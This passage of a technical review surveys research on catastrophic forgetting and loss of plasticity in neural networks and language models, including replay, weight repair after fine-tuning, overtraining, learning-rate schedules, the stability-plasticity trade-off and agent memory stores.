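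A model with two million parameters learned addition, reversing digits, sorting digits and a second kind of addition, one after another. Without replay, its accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed completely. Replaying examples that the model had generated itself prevented any forgetting. In the Verilog experiment, which used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the KL penalty worked as well on self-generated text as on another model's pretraining data. Replay also let small models train quickly at a high learning rate without the usual damage. Generating the text and training on it takes extra computation. The method also probably protects abilities less well if they rarely appear in the text the model generates.

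### Limited capacity or avoidable damage?

If a network has no spare capacity, learning something new must displace something old, whatever the training method. Marek and colleagues pretrained models with six million parameters mainly on English and fine-tuned them on Spanish. One was pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter, and another on 17,000. With a KL penalty on self-generated text, the lightly trained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The heavily trained model could improve at one language only by getting worse at the other. Among models of different sizes with the same pretraining loss, larger ones forgot less.

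Both capacity and optimisation can cause forgetting. Capacity sets a minimum amount of forgetting that no penalty can remove, and ordinary training often causes far more. In a separate comparison across many model sizes and amounts of pretraining, adding replay reduced forgetting much more than making the model larger. Shenfeld and colleagues' results also suggest that capacity isn't the usual limit in chemistry fine-tuning, since reinforcement learning taught the 3-billion-parameter model the task with little forgetting.

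Most of Marek and colleagues' models had at most 46 million parameters, and only the Verilog experiment used one with about a billion. They inferred spare capacity from model size and pretraining loss instead of measuring how much information the models stored. Some small public models have trained on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter, so they may be near their limits, but these experiments don't establish that. (The next section covers the effect of longer pretraining on plasticity.)

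### Repairing a model after fine-tuning

Some of the damage can be undone without any further training. Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned ones to get the total change, Δ, in each weight matrix. They then use singular value decomposition to measure the strength of each direction in Δ. Their method, DG-Hard, keeps the strong directions and discards the weak ones, on the theory that the strong ones contain what the model learned and the weak ones are mostly noise accumulated during training:

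repaired weights = base weights + strong part of Δ

The method needs no data. For a large square matrix, it discards directions whose singular values are below about 2.86 times the median. If the median were 1, it would keep directions with singular values of 9 and 4 and discard one with a singular value of 2.

They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on seven tasks each and tested every model on nine other benchmarks. Of the 126 scores, 30 fell by at least three points and 55 rose by at least three. Filtering recovered 81% of the losses on average, while keeping 73% of the gains on other benchmarks and 97% of the accuracy on the new task. The largest drop was in Qwen3.5-4B's score on school maths, which fell from 93.0% to 1.1% after training on medical questions. Filtering reportedly recovered 87.6% of that loss, which implies a score of about 82%. In several cases, filtering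 also partly restored the models' tendency to refuse harmful requests, which fine-tuning had weakened.

A simpler method, averaging the base and fine-tuned weights, restored almost as much of the lost ability (76%) and retained just as much of the new task. It kept only 56% of the incidental gains, so filtering is better mainly because it preserves more of them. Filtering's high recovery rate therefore doesn't by itself show that the directions it discarded were noise. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* had traced forgetting in adapters to strong new directions, which this filter would tend to keep.

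The repaired models could do both the new task and the old ones, so most of the measured damage wasn't necessary for the new task. This doesn't show that the fine-tuned weights still contained the old abilities, because discarding part of Δ restores the base model's weights in those directions and so brings back information from the base model. Restoring all the base weights would recover every old ability, even one that fine-tuning had completely erased. Tests that use only the fine-tuned model give stronger evidence that knowledge survived. In the biography experiment, for example, brief retraining on some questions restored answers to others.

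## Do large language models lose plasticity?

Small language models lose plasticity if training goes on long enough. In the longest experiment on real text, the loss was modest and began later in larger models. Models with a billion or more parameters can also become harder to fine-tune after very long pretraining, but much of that difficulty seems to arise because they forget more.

### Eight languages in repeated cycles

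Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained GPT-style models on English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, in that order, and repeated the sequence for up to 48 cycles. Each turn on a language was a task of 5 billion tokens, so a cycle took 40 billion. The models came in eight sizes, from 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting the embeddings (the table that gives each token in the vocabulary its own vector).

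After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on the probing task, 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese. Vietnamese belongs to a different language family from the other eight languages, so knowing those should help little. They tested the copy about 100 times during the probe and compared the area under its loss curve with the area after the first cycle. They also reset the optimiser at the start of every task, which rules out Adam's running averages from earlier tasks as the cause of a decline.

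In the models with 5 and 12 million parameters, the area began to rise right after the first cycle, which means Vietnamese was becoming harder to learn. Larger models improved at first, with the area falling by 0.5% in the 53-million-parameter model and by more than 1.5% in the largest one, but all eight models eventually got worse.

These changes are small, and the choice of a single pretraining language had a similar effect. A 5-million-parameter model pretrained only on Russian had an area 1.7% larger than one pretrained only on English. Repeated text may also have contributed to the later decline, because each language had 100 billion tokens of training text and any run longer than 20 cycles had to reuse some of it.

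### When the decline begins

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues define the onset of plasticity loss as the task after which a model learned Vietnamese best, which is the lowest point on its curve. To find it more precisely, they added probes within cycles, but only after Chinese, German and Russian, because these three have similar effects on Vietnamese. They then averaged each group of three neighbouring probes and fitted a power law to the lowest points:

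T = 0.000013 × P^0.8269

Here T is the number of tasks before the decline begins and P is the number of non-embedding parameters. For a model with one billion parameters, T is about 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. For seven billion, it is about 1,800 tasks, or 9 trillion tokens. Because T is proportional to P^0.8269, doubling a model's size multiplies T by about 1.77, so larger models decline later, but the delay grows more slowly than model size.

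The table compares the measured onsets with those the law gives.

| Parameters | Measured onset (tasks) | Onset from the law |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 6 | 4 |
| 12 million | 6 | 9 |
| 27 million | 16 | 19 |
| 39 million | 18 | 25 |
| 53 million | 54 | 32 |
| 83 million | 54 | 46 |
| 106 million | 62 | 56 |
| 314 million | 118 | 138 |

The general trend is clear, but the extrapolation is weak. A seven-billion-parameter model is 22 times as large as the largest one in the table, and the 12- and 53-million-parameter models both lie some distance from the line. The lowest point of a shallow, noisy curve is also hard to locate, and each average covers most of a cycle, so an estimated onset could easily be wrong by several tasks.

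The exponent has a standard error of 0.10, which gives a 95% confidence range of about 0.58 to 1.08. This range includes 1, so the onset could grow in direct proportion to model size. Even if a power law is the right formula, the eight points only narrow the onset for a model with seven billion parameters to between about 2 and 34 trillion tokens. A straight line fits the points almost as well, but when the researchers left out one model at a time and predicted its onset from the others, the typical error was 31 tasks for the straight line and 18 for the power law.

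The learning rate adds another uncertainty. The researchers chose the rates that gave the lowest loss after only 5 billion tokens of English, then held them constant after a short warm-up at the start of every task. Developers of large models usually lower the rate towards the end of pretraining, which can change how the model responds to later training. The best rate fell with model size, from 0.003 for the smallest model to 0.001 for the largest. Some of the delay in larger models may therefore come from their lower learning rates.

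### Decline without a change of task

To test whether switching languages caused the decline, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained their 5-, 12- and 27-million-parameter models on all eight languages mixed together. Every 5 billion tokens, they measured how well each model could learn Vietnamese. All three eventually got worse at it, and the smallest again declined before the largest.

Switching languages did seem to speed up the decline. The 27-million-parameter model fell below its first probe result after 320 billion tokens when the languages alternated, and after 475 billion when they were mixed. The mixed-language figure is about 17,000 tokens per parameter, or 4,000 if the parameter count includes embeddings. Both ratios are far above the 20 or so tokens per parameter usually recommended for making the best use of a fixed amount of computation.

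The researchers looked for a cause inside the models and did not find one. The average size of the weights generally grew, as it often does in networks that lose plasticity. But in the 106-million-parameter model it shrank between the eighth and twentieth cycles as learning got worse, and in the 53-million-parameter model it grew over the first seven cycles while learning improved.

The share of dormant units did not match the decline either. By the end, more than 95% of the units in one layer of the 53-million-parameter model were dormant, as were nearly 80% in one layer of the 106-million-parameter model. The 12-million-parameter model lost more plasticity than both, yet its share of dormant units stopped rising after the fifth cycle.

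The third possible cause was attention. The entropy of an attention head measures how evenly it draws on earlier tokens. A head with very high entropy averages over almost all of them, while one with very low entropy uses only a few. Both extremes became more common in some models, but not consistently. Heads with very low entropy became more common in the 53-million-parameter model and less common in the 106-million-parameter one. Heads with very high entropy became more common before the onset in the 106-million-parameter model and after it in the 12-million-parameter model. None of the three measures covers the curvature of the loss, which tracked plasticity more closely than feature rank did in the image experiments of Prakash and colleagues.

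### Overtraining in a billion-parameter model

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found a related problem at a more practical scale. They took copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. The base model kept improving with more pretraining. But after fine-tuning, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on an instruction-following test and about 2% lower on science questions than the copy pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Overall, the 3-trillion-token copy did about as well as one with half as much pretraining.

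They call this *catastrophic overtraining* and attribute it to models becoming more sensitive to weight changes as pretraining continues. In a controlled experiment, they pretrained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens and then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models with more pretraining, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. Extra pretraining therefore gives a model a better starting point but makes it lose more during fine-tuning, and beyond some point the loss exceeds the gain.

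Their analysis of a two-layer linear network, which learns strong features before weak ones, shows how this can happen. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the pretraining loss by σ². If noise with variance γ² then disturbs the weights, that feature adds 2dγ²σ to the loss, where d is the number of inputs. Suppose 2dγ² is 0.5:

| Strength of feature | Loss saved by learning it | Loss added by noise |
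|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

When the network is disturbed, the strong feature is still clearly useful, but the weak one does more harm than good. Late pretraining adds mostly weak features, so it improves the undisturbed network but makes the disturbed one worse.

### The part played by the learning rate

The OLMo-1B checkpoints all came from a single pretraining run in which the learning rate fell over time. Later checkpoints therefore had both more training and a lower learning rate, and either could explain their greater sensitivity.

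Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that the learning rate matters more than the number of training tokens. They studied SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B, whose developers had kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only near the end. Sensitivity to noise stayed flat while the rate was constant and rose sharply once it began to fall. In SmolLM3-3B, forgetting after fine-tuning rose sharply at the same point. If the number of tokens were the main cause, forgetting should have risen throughout pretraining.

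The proposed mechanism depends on curvature. When the curvature is greater than 2/η, where η is the learning rate, a weight overshoots its best value by more than its original distance from it and moves further away each time. Training therefore can't settle anywhere with a curvature above 2/η. Cutting the rate from 0.001 to 0.0001 raises this limit from 2,000 to 20,000, and the model can move into a much narrower valley. There, the same change in the weights raises the loss more:

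rise in old loss ≈ ½ × (length of the weight change)² × (curvature along it)

The limit of 2/η comes from plain gradient descent, so it applies only loosely to language models trained with Adam, which rescales its steps. Rofin and colleagues also acknowledge that their evidence from pretrained models is correlational.

Experiments that changed pretraining give more direct support. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) used an optimiser that favours weights whose loss stays low even after a small harmful change. In a 60-million-parameter model fine-tuned on code, this cut the rise in pretraining loss from about 0.5 to 0.1 at the same level of new learning. Raising the learning rate and shortening its final decay also reduced forgetting. Pretraining loss was lowest when the decay lasted for 20% of training, but forgetting was lowest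 at 5%, the shortest decay tested.

The special optimiser roughly doubles the computation needed for each step, so at larger scale Watts and colleagues used it only in a late stage of training. They took a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, already pretrained on 4 trillion tokens, and used the optimiser to train it on 50 billion more. After fine-tuning on maths, the model forgot 31% less than one given the same extra training with the ordinary optimiser.

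Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, pretrained models without decaying the learning rate. Their 8-billion-parameter model finished pretraining with a loss 0.127 higher than the best model with decay, but after fine-tuning it scored an average of 1.1 points more than the best of those models. With one billion parameters, the loss was 0.071 higher and the advantage after fine-tuning was only 0.3 points. The ordering also held in a run of 2 trillion tokens.

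The number of pretraining tokens probably still matters. Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in all their small controlled models, and those with more pretraining were still more sensitive. But longer runs also spend more steps at low learning rates, so this experiment doesn't fully separate the two causes.

### Loss of plasticity or greater forgetting?

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues interpret the overtraining result as loss of plasticity and note that it fits their law. The law predicts onset at 1.8 trillion tokens for a 1-billion-parameter model, and OLMo-1B showed problems beyond about 2.5 trillion. It predicts onset at 9 trillion tokens for a 7-billion-parameter model, and Springer and colleagues found no overtraining in OLMo models of that size up to 3 trillion. Rofin and colleagues give almost the opposite account, in which overtrained models have become more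 plastic and so pick up new features and lose old ones more easily.

Most of the evidence points to greater forgetting rather than a loss of plasticity. Noise damages heavily pretrained models more, even though it involves no learning. Quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits, doesn't involve learning either, and the model that Watts and colleagues trained to tolerate small changes lost 40% less performance from it. When Springer and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-1B to handle images, extra pretraining kept improving its scores on the new task, but its scores on text benchmarks fell further.

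Some results also suggest that models learn new tasks less well after heavy pretraining. When Springer and colleagues picked the best learning rate for each new task, their most heavily pretrained small models did worse on old web text for four of the six fine-tuning datasets, and worse on the new task for two. OLMo-1B's lower instruction-following score also measures performance on the new task. But answering an instruction well takes general knowledge, so a model that forgets more during fine-tuning may score lower even if it learns the new style just as easily.

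A lower score on a new task is by definition loss of plasticity, whatever the cause. But the cause matters for choosing a remedy, because smaller updates or replay could prevent damage to old knowledge but wouldn't help a model that has trouble learning. The Vietnamese probe measures learning much more directly than the instruction-following test does, so the agreement between the two studies only weakly supports the scaling law, especially as the law is uncertain enough to fit many outcomes.

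Pretraining choices can also affect how well a model learns later, even without a long sequence of tasks. For *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), Han, Bordt and colleagues pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of weight decay and fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. Models with more than the usual decay of 0.1 did better. For a billion-parameter model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, a decay of 0.1 gave the lowest pretraining loss, but 0.3 gave the best results on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. The multilingual experiment used 0.1 throughout, so stronger decay might have delayed the onsets of plasticity loss.

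### The readout as a bottleneck

Ren and colleagues propose a mechanism for loss of plasticity in the readout. The force f that a training token exerts on the vocabulary scores, which they also use to explain forgetting, doesn't reach the layers below the readout directly. Those layers receive Wᵀf, the force after it has passed back through the readout matrix W. The *readout transmission* for a task measures how much of the force gets through:

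R = average over the task's tokens of ‖Wᵀf‖² / ‖f‖²

Suppose the correct token is A but the model is almost certain of B. The force is then about 1 on A and −1 on B, with a squared length of 2, and Wᵀf is the readout row for A minus the row for B. The table shows two cases in which every row has length 1.

| Row for A | Row for B | Difference | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, −1) | 1 |
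| (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.2, −0.6) | 0.2 |

In the second case, the model's error is just as large, but the two rows are so similar that the lower layers, which could correct it, receive only a weak signal favoring A over B.

Ren and colleagues trained language models on about 100 million tokens of medical text from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. As training went on, transmission fell for three unrelated tasks (school maths, Python programming and general questions) but not for medical text. Copies saved later in training were also slower to learn the three tasks, but not slower to learn new medical text. Transmission fell by almost the same amount with and without weight decay, so a general shrinking of the weights doesn't explain the fall.

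They then restored the original readout before fine-tuning on a new task. This recovered part of the lost plasticity, and restoring the last four layers as well recovered a modest amount more. Across models, tasks and saved copies, the fall in transmission had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the benefit of restoring the readout. For the unrelated tasks alone, the correlation was 0.73.

The correlation supports the idea that the readout is involved, but it is hard to say how, partly because forgetting could produce much of the same pattern. Training on medical text may damage abilities that help with maths or programming, so a later copy may start those tasks with a higher loss. That would enlarge the area under its loss curve even if it then improved just as fast. Restoring the original readout would also repair some of this damage.

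The other problem is that Adam's rescaling largely compensates for a uniformly weak signal, so lower transmission should slow learning mainly if some directions weaken more than others. Ren and colleagues suggest that a weak signal to the lower layers could leave more of the learning to the readout, making it even more specialised. They say this feedback loop could make the problem worse but is not a necessary step.

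Transmission generally fell when four families of models trained on 300 million tokens of mixed web text, science, maths, code and questions, but the size and speed of the fall depended strongly on the model and the learning rate. In another experiment, small models were fine-tuned on three tasks in turn, with 20 passes through each. The readout shifted towards the current task, but later tasks became only slightly harder to learn. Restoring the readout discards what it has learned since, so it isn't a practical remedy.

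Learning can slow after 100 million tokens here, although the multilingual law predicts an onset after trillions, because Ren and colleagues use as their reference a pretrained model with a large head start on maths and programming. Narrow medical training can quickly erode that head start. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues chose a probing language for which there was little head start to lose.

### Models in everyday use

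None of these studies tested plasticity in a model with more than 8 billion parameters, and the models trained on dozens of large tasks in sequence had at most 314 million. Applying these results to the largest deployed models therefore requires extrapolation.

Some smaller models in wide use may already be past the predicted onset. Meta trained Llama-3-8B on 15 trillion tokens, and the multilingual law predicts an onset of about 10 trillion for a model with 8 billion parameters. Llama-3-8B still learned new facts without difficulty in experiments by Prashant and colleagues. This is consistent with the law, because the onset is the point where a model learns best, and a model well past it may still learn almost as well. The law doesn't predict how steeply the ability to learn declines after the onset.

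For a developer who fine-tunes a model a few times, forgetting is the larger known risk. Ordinary fine-tuning can lower scores on old abilities by tens of percentage points, whereas the multilingual experiment needed careful averaging just to find where plasticity began to fall. A model that keeps training on new data for years could go much further past that point, but none of these experiments trained a billion-parameter model for that long.

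## Must a network give up new learning to keep old knowledge?

A network doesn't always have to give up new learning to keep old knowledge. A network of fixed size can store only a limited amount, but networks often forget long before they reach that limit. Many methods retain old knowledge partly by restricting new learning, but a few improve on ordinary training at both retaining old knowledge and learning new tasks.

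### Three claims about the trade-off

The statement that stability and plasticity conflict can mean at least three things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| A network of fixed size is full | Training on all the data together still can't do well on both old and new tasks | The same network does well on both when trained on everything together |
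| A given method trades one for the other | New learning falls as the method's strength rises and forgetting falls | A stronger setting improves one without harming the other |
| No method can improve both | A proof that covers every possible method | One method that does better on both with the same network, data and computation |

Every network has limited capacity. A network with N weights of b bits each has 2^(bN) possible settings, so it can't memorise more than bN bits. For a billion 16-bit weights, that is 2 gigabytes. The heavily pretrained small model of Marek and colleagues seemed to be near its limit, since it could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. Larger models may have more room. *PLATE*, a fine-tuning method, relies on the observation that many pathways in a large model do essentially the same job.

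Enlarging a network can also help. In *SCALE* (2026), enlarged language models forgot less English while making competitive gains in Korean. Training can store Korean in the added weights without changing the old ones, so this result doesn't prove that the original models had no spare capacity.

If two tasks require different answers to the same input, and nothing indicates which task the network is doing, it can't do both, however many weights it has.

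A method can improve on ordinary training both in learning new tasks and in retaining old ones. On rotated digits, gradient episodic memory learned each task better than ordinary training did and forgot much less. But it stored examples of the old tasks, so this result doesn't show whether a method without them could do the same.

### Drawing and reading the curve

To see whether a method trades new learning for retention, researchers can train copies of one network on the same new task, changing only the method's strength. They then plot each copy's performance on old tasks on the horizontal axis and on the new task on the vertical axis. Points that run from top left to bottom right show a trade-off. A method whose curve lies further up and to the right is better at both. If two curves cross, the better method depends on how much retention the user needs.

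For example, suppose an old task has the loss ½w₁², so its best weight is 0, and a new task has the loss ½(w₁ − 1)², so its best weight is 1. An importance penalty of (λ/2)w₁² pulls the weight back towards 0. Now suppose the network has a second weight that the old task doesn't use, and the new loss is ½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)². Both weights start at 0.

| Network | Penalty λ | Loss on new task | Rise in old loss |
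|---|---|---|---|
| One weight | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| One weight | 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| One weight | 9 | 0.405 | 0.005 |
| Two weights | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Two weights | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With one weight, the penalty can only lower the loss on one task by raising it on the other. Adding a second weight makes forgetting avoidable. Ordinary training still damages the old task because it raises both weights to 0.5, but training with the penalty leads to w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1, which suits both tasks.

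*TRACER* (2026), a study of recommender systems, plots new learning on the vertical axis and retention on the horizontal axis, and subtracts a baseline's scores from both so that the baseline is at the origin. Points to the upper right represent more learning and more retention than the baseline, and points to the upper left represent more learning but less retention.

Measuring the change in a model's performance on old tasks can also give a different answer from measuring its final level. Studying weight decay, Han and colleagues found that the models that learned new tasks best also tended to score higher on old benchmarks after fine-tuning, although some of them had lost more from their own starting points. A model that falls from 70% to 66% is less stable than one that stays at 60%, but it is better at the old tasks.

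### Methods that kept old features but learned few new ones

In *On the Stability-Plasticity Dilemma of Class-Incremental Learning*, Kim and Han (2023) asked whether image networks can still learn new features when trained with methods that reduce forgetting. They first trained ResNet-18 networks on 500 ImageNet categories, then added 100 at a time until the networks had trained on all 1,000. Most methods could store 20 images from each old category.

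After each stage, they froze the features and trained a new readout on the full ImageNet training set. If a network was learning useful features from the new categories, this readout's accuracy should have risen.

| Method | After 500 categories | After 1,000 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with stored images | 60.4% | 52.2% | −8.2 |
| iCaRL | 61.8% | 53.9% | −7.9 |
| LUCIR | 62.1% | 62.8% | +0.7 |
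| SSIL | 62.5% | 63.5% | +1.0 |
| POD | 62.9% | 62.6% | −0.3 |
| AANet | 62.5% | 62.8% | +0.3 |
| AFC | 62.9% | 62.9% | 0.0 |
| DER (adds a network at each stage) | 60.0% | 66.9% | +6.9 |
| Joint training on all categories so far | 60.4% | 70.8% | +10.4 |

Five of the methods ended within one point of where they started. They prevented most of the damage that fine-tuning caused, but their features were hardly more useful after training on 500 new categories. LUCIR and AANet did learn something about each new group, but lost it when training moved to the next group.

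Kim and Han then tried freezing the features after the first stage and training only a readout for each new group. This simple approach reached a final accuracy of 60.5%, higher than every existing method they tested except DER. A method can therefore do well on the usual accuracy scores without learning any new features.

Joint training reached 70.8% with the same ResNet-18, so capacity doesn't explain the result. The network could hold much better features, at least when it had all the data. DER came closer to joint training by freezing each old network and adding a new one, which left six networks to run at the end. Copying only the last group of layers instead of the whole network cut the computation by up to 65% and raised the gain to 8.4 points.

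Each method's results are reported at only one strength, so they don't show how the balance between keeping old knowledge and learning new categories changes with strength. They also don't show a lasting loss of plasticity, because the restrained networks learned little while a method held their features in place and might have learned well without it. Starting with 500 categories also gave the networks good features before the test began, although joint training shows that there was plenty left to learn.

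The methods date from before most work on language models, and a direct repetition with current methods would be valuable. *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (2026) still describes many methods as focused on stability. *Stability Does Not Mirror Plasticity* (2026) similarly notes that studies that train only some of a model's layers have usually emphasised either learning or retention, and it measures both for different parts of a transformer.

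### Does feature collapse force a network to overwrite?

A network might also lose stability and plasticity together. Zhu and Jin (2026), in *Why Do Neural Networks Forget*, argue that training on successive tasks compresses a network's features into fewer directions. This compression can hinder later learning, and in their account it also causes forgetting, because a network with no free directions left for a new task has to overwrite the old ones.

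Researchers trained two small networks on five pairs of digits and two larger ones on 20 groups of CIFAR-100 categories. They trained each network with ordinary training, output matching, and replay with up to 2,000 stored examples. In a simple digit network under ordinary training, the effective rank of the features fell from about 45 after the second task to about 12 after the fourth, while forgetting rose sharply. With replay, the rank kept rising and the network forgot almost nothing. On CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 ended with an accuracy of about 20% under ordinary training, nearly 60% with output matching and nearly 80% with replay. Its feature rank was also much higher with output matching and replay than with ordinary training.

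Zhu and Jin call the relationship strong because the curves move together, but they don't report a correlation coefficient. Even a high correlation wouldn't show that collapse forces overwriting. When a network trains on five new categories alone, its features need to separate only those five, which can lower the rank. The loss also contains no old examples, which allows forgetting. Replay changes both conditions, so rank and retention could rise together even if neither affected the other.

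Some of their own results go against the explanation. A digit network with recurrent layers had a low feature rank under all three kinds of training, yet it forgot almost nothing with replay. In ResNet-18, output matching caused the worst collapse in the rank of the early layers' weights, but much less forgetting than ordinary training. Forgetting can also happen without any collapse. Ramasesh and colleagues froze a network's features and trained only the readout, so the feature rank couldn't change, but the network still forgot.

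Zhu and Jin also used effective rank, an unreliable sign of plasticity, instead of measuring plasticity with a probing task. A better test would be to raise the effective rank while training on the same new data, without replay, and check whether accuracy on old tasks improves.

### Protecting useful weights and disturbing the rest

A method could in principle address both forgetting and loss of plasticity by treating weights differently according to how useful they are. Elsayed and Mahmood (2024), in *Addressing Loss of Plasticity and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning*, propose *utility-based perturbed gradient descent* (UPGD), which makes smaller changes to useful weights and adds random noise that mostly affects the others.

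The utility of a weight is the amount by which the loss would rise if the weight were set to zero. Testing every weight this way would take far too long, so they estimate it from the slope g and curvature h of the loss:

U ≈ −g × w + ½ × h × w²

For a weight of 0.5 with a slope of −0.2 and a curvature of 0.8, this gives 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. The algorithm keeps a running average of each weight's utility, divides it by the largest in the network and converts the result to a score Ū between 0 and 1. It then updates the weight by

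w ← w − η × (g + noise) × (1 − Ū)

A weight with a score of 1 wouldn't move at all, but the sigmoid function that converts utility into a score gives the most useful weight only 0.73 and a weight with zero utility 0.5. For the same gradient and noise, the most useful weight therefore still moves about 54% as far as one with zero utility.

Most of the experiments also leave out the curvature term, for a fair comparison with methods that use only slopes. The remaining term is zero wherever the slope is zero, so an essential weight can look useless once the network has learned its task. Elsayed and Mahmood found that this estimate became less accurate as learning levelled off. The estimate also reflects recent data, like the usefulness score in continual backpropagation, so weights needed only for an old task gradually lose their protection.

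The method doesn't need stored examples or notice of when tasks change. The researchers tested it on streams of a million images, which the network saw one at a time:

- *Digits with pixels rescrambled every 5,000 images.* Old features are of little use here, so this mainly tests plasticity. UPGD and shrink-and-perturb kept their accuracy steady, while a streaming version of elastic weight consolidation (EWC) declined.
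- *CIFAR-10 with labels reshuffled every 2,500 images.* The same features remain useful, so a network can improve by keeping them. Ordinary training with Adam and weight decay levelled off at slightly above 40%, while methods that protect weights kept improving.
- *Letters and digits with reshuffled labels.* Most methods lost plasticity, but UPGD kept improving.

On a harder set of photographs with reshuffled labels, methods that protect weights, such as EWC, did best, while shrink-and-perturb maintained only a lower accuracy. UPGD's advantage was doing well across all the problems.

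These results show that a network can keep useful features and stay able to learn, but not that it can still perform old tasks. Elsayed and Mahmood define forgetting as a fall in accuracy on the incoming data from one period to the next, and never retest old tasks. After the labels are reshuffled, the old answers are no longer correct. A network that lost plasticity would also score worse on this measure, so they measure plasticity separately, as the share of the loss on each example that one update removes.

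### Is forgetting "totally curable"?

Richard Sutton, a reinforcement learning pioneer who helped develop continual backpropagation, is more optimistic than most. *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sequoia Capital's summary of a 2026 interview, reports his view that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind that algorithm. Sutton and Javed, his former student, founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience.

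There is a reasonable case that a network can keep old knowledge and still learn. Continual backpropagation preserved plasticity over 5,000 image tasks by replacing only little-used units. UPGD applies a similar idea to individual weights and also directly protects the useful ones. But continual backpropagation doesn't prevent forgetting on its own, and neither method has been shown to retain thousands of old tasks. A solution of this kind would need a way to recognise what will be useful again after a long period of disuse.

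Sutton and Javed also hold that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, so an agent must keep updating its approximations. If so, an agent of fixed size must eventually discard something, and calling forgetting "curable" can only mean that the agent can stop losing what it still needs.

### Language models on a sequence of eight tasks

Evidence from larger language models suggests that better methods can improve retention with little or no loss of new learning. *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning* (2026) trained Llama-3-8B on eight tasks, including stance detection in Chinese, science questions, meeting summaries and Python code. It compared its singular-vector selection method with PiSSA and MiLoRA, two versions of LoRA that start from the strongest and weakest directions of each weight matrix, respectively. The last column is an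 estimate from the other two.

| Method | Final average | Backward transfer | Average right after each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| PiSSA, two matrices per layer | 47.8 | −2.5 | 50.0 |
| PiSSA, all matrices | 39.8 | −4.2 | 43.5 |
| MiLoRA, two matrices per layer | 47.9 | −1.6 | 49.3 |
| MiLoRA, all matrices | 48.5 | −1.7 | 49.9 |
| Singular-vector selection | 49.6 | −0.9 | 50.4 |

The new method forgot least and learned new tasks at least as well as the others, though its lead in new learning was only about 0.4 points. PiSSA did worse on both measures when it trained all the matrices, so training more of a model doesn't necessarily increase plasticity. These results come from one order of tasks and one setting per method, and eight tasks are too few to reveal a slow loss of plasticity.

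*SLoRA* (2026), which filters supposedly noisy parts out of LoRA updates, reports up to 12% higher final accuracy and 29% less forgetting. Less forgetting raises final accuracy by itself, so these figures don't show whether the model also learned new tasks better. Reinforcement learning gives a clearer case of improvement in both learning and retention. It can adapt more slowly than supervised fine-tuning, but on Chen and colleagues' arithmetic task it produced larger gains and almost no forgetting.

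Partial resets can also improve on an existing trade-off between learning new data and keeping old knowledge. *FIRE* (2026) pretrained a small GPT model on Wikipedia text and then on a mixture that added web text. A full reset did poorly because it discarded too much. Shrink-and-perturb did better by keeping part of the old weights, and the paper's own reinitialisation method did better still.

### Memory outside the weights

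An agent built on a language model can store its experience as text instead of changing the model's weights. Nothing then overwrites the old records, but the model can read only a limited number of them at once. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that this moves the trade-off between new learning and old knowledge from the weights to the memory store. For example, saving new records freely helps an agent adapt quickly but fills the store with duplicates and contradictions.

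*When Continual Learning Moves to Memory* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2026) tested this in two simulated environments. In ALFWorld, a text-based household, task A was to put an object somewhere, and task B was to clean an object and then put it somewhere. In BabyAI, a grid world, task A mixed several kinds of instruction, and task B was to find an object. The agent stored either full records of its attempts or short lessons drawn from them. The table shows success on task B.

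| Environment and memory | No memory | Memory from B only | Memory from A, then B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, full records | 54% | 80.5% | 71.0% |
| ALFWorld, short lessons | 54% | 65.5% | 72.0% |
| BabyAI, full records | 49% | 53.5% | 46.0% |
| BabyAI, short lessons | 49% | 46.0% | 55.0% |

Full records from task A made the agent worse at task B. In ALFWorld, they could lead it to put an object down without cleaning it. Short lessons carried over better, although in ALFWorld the two kinds of memory performed almost equally by the end. When the agent learned task B first, later experience with task A lowered success on task B by 4 to 5.5 points with full records. With short lessons, success on task B fell by 3.5 points in ALFWorld and rose by 3.5 in BabyAI. Each test set had only 100 cases, so differences this small could be due to chance.

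Transfer scores can mislead here too. When the BabyAI agent stored each lesson separately, earlier experience raised its success on task B from 32% to 47%. That 15-point gain was the largest in the study, but 47% is still below the 49% the agent achieved with no memory.

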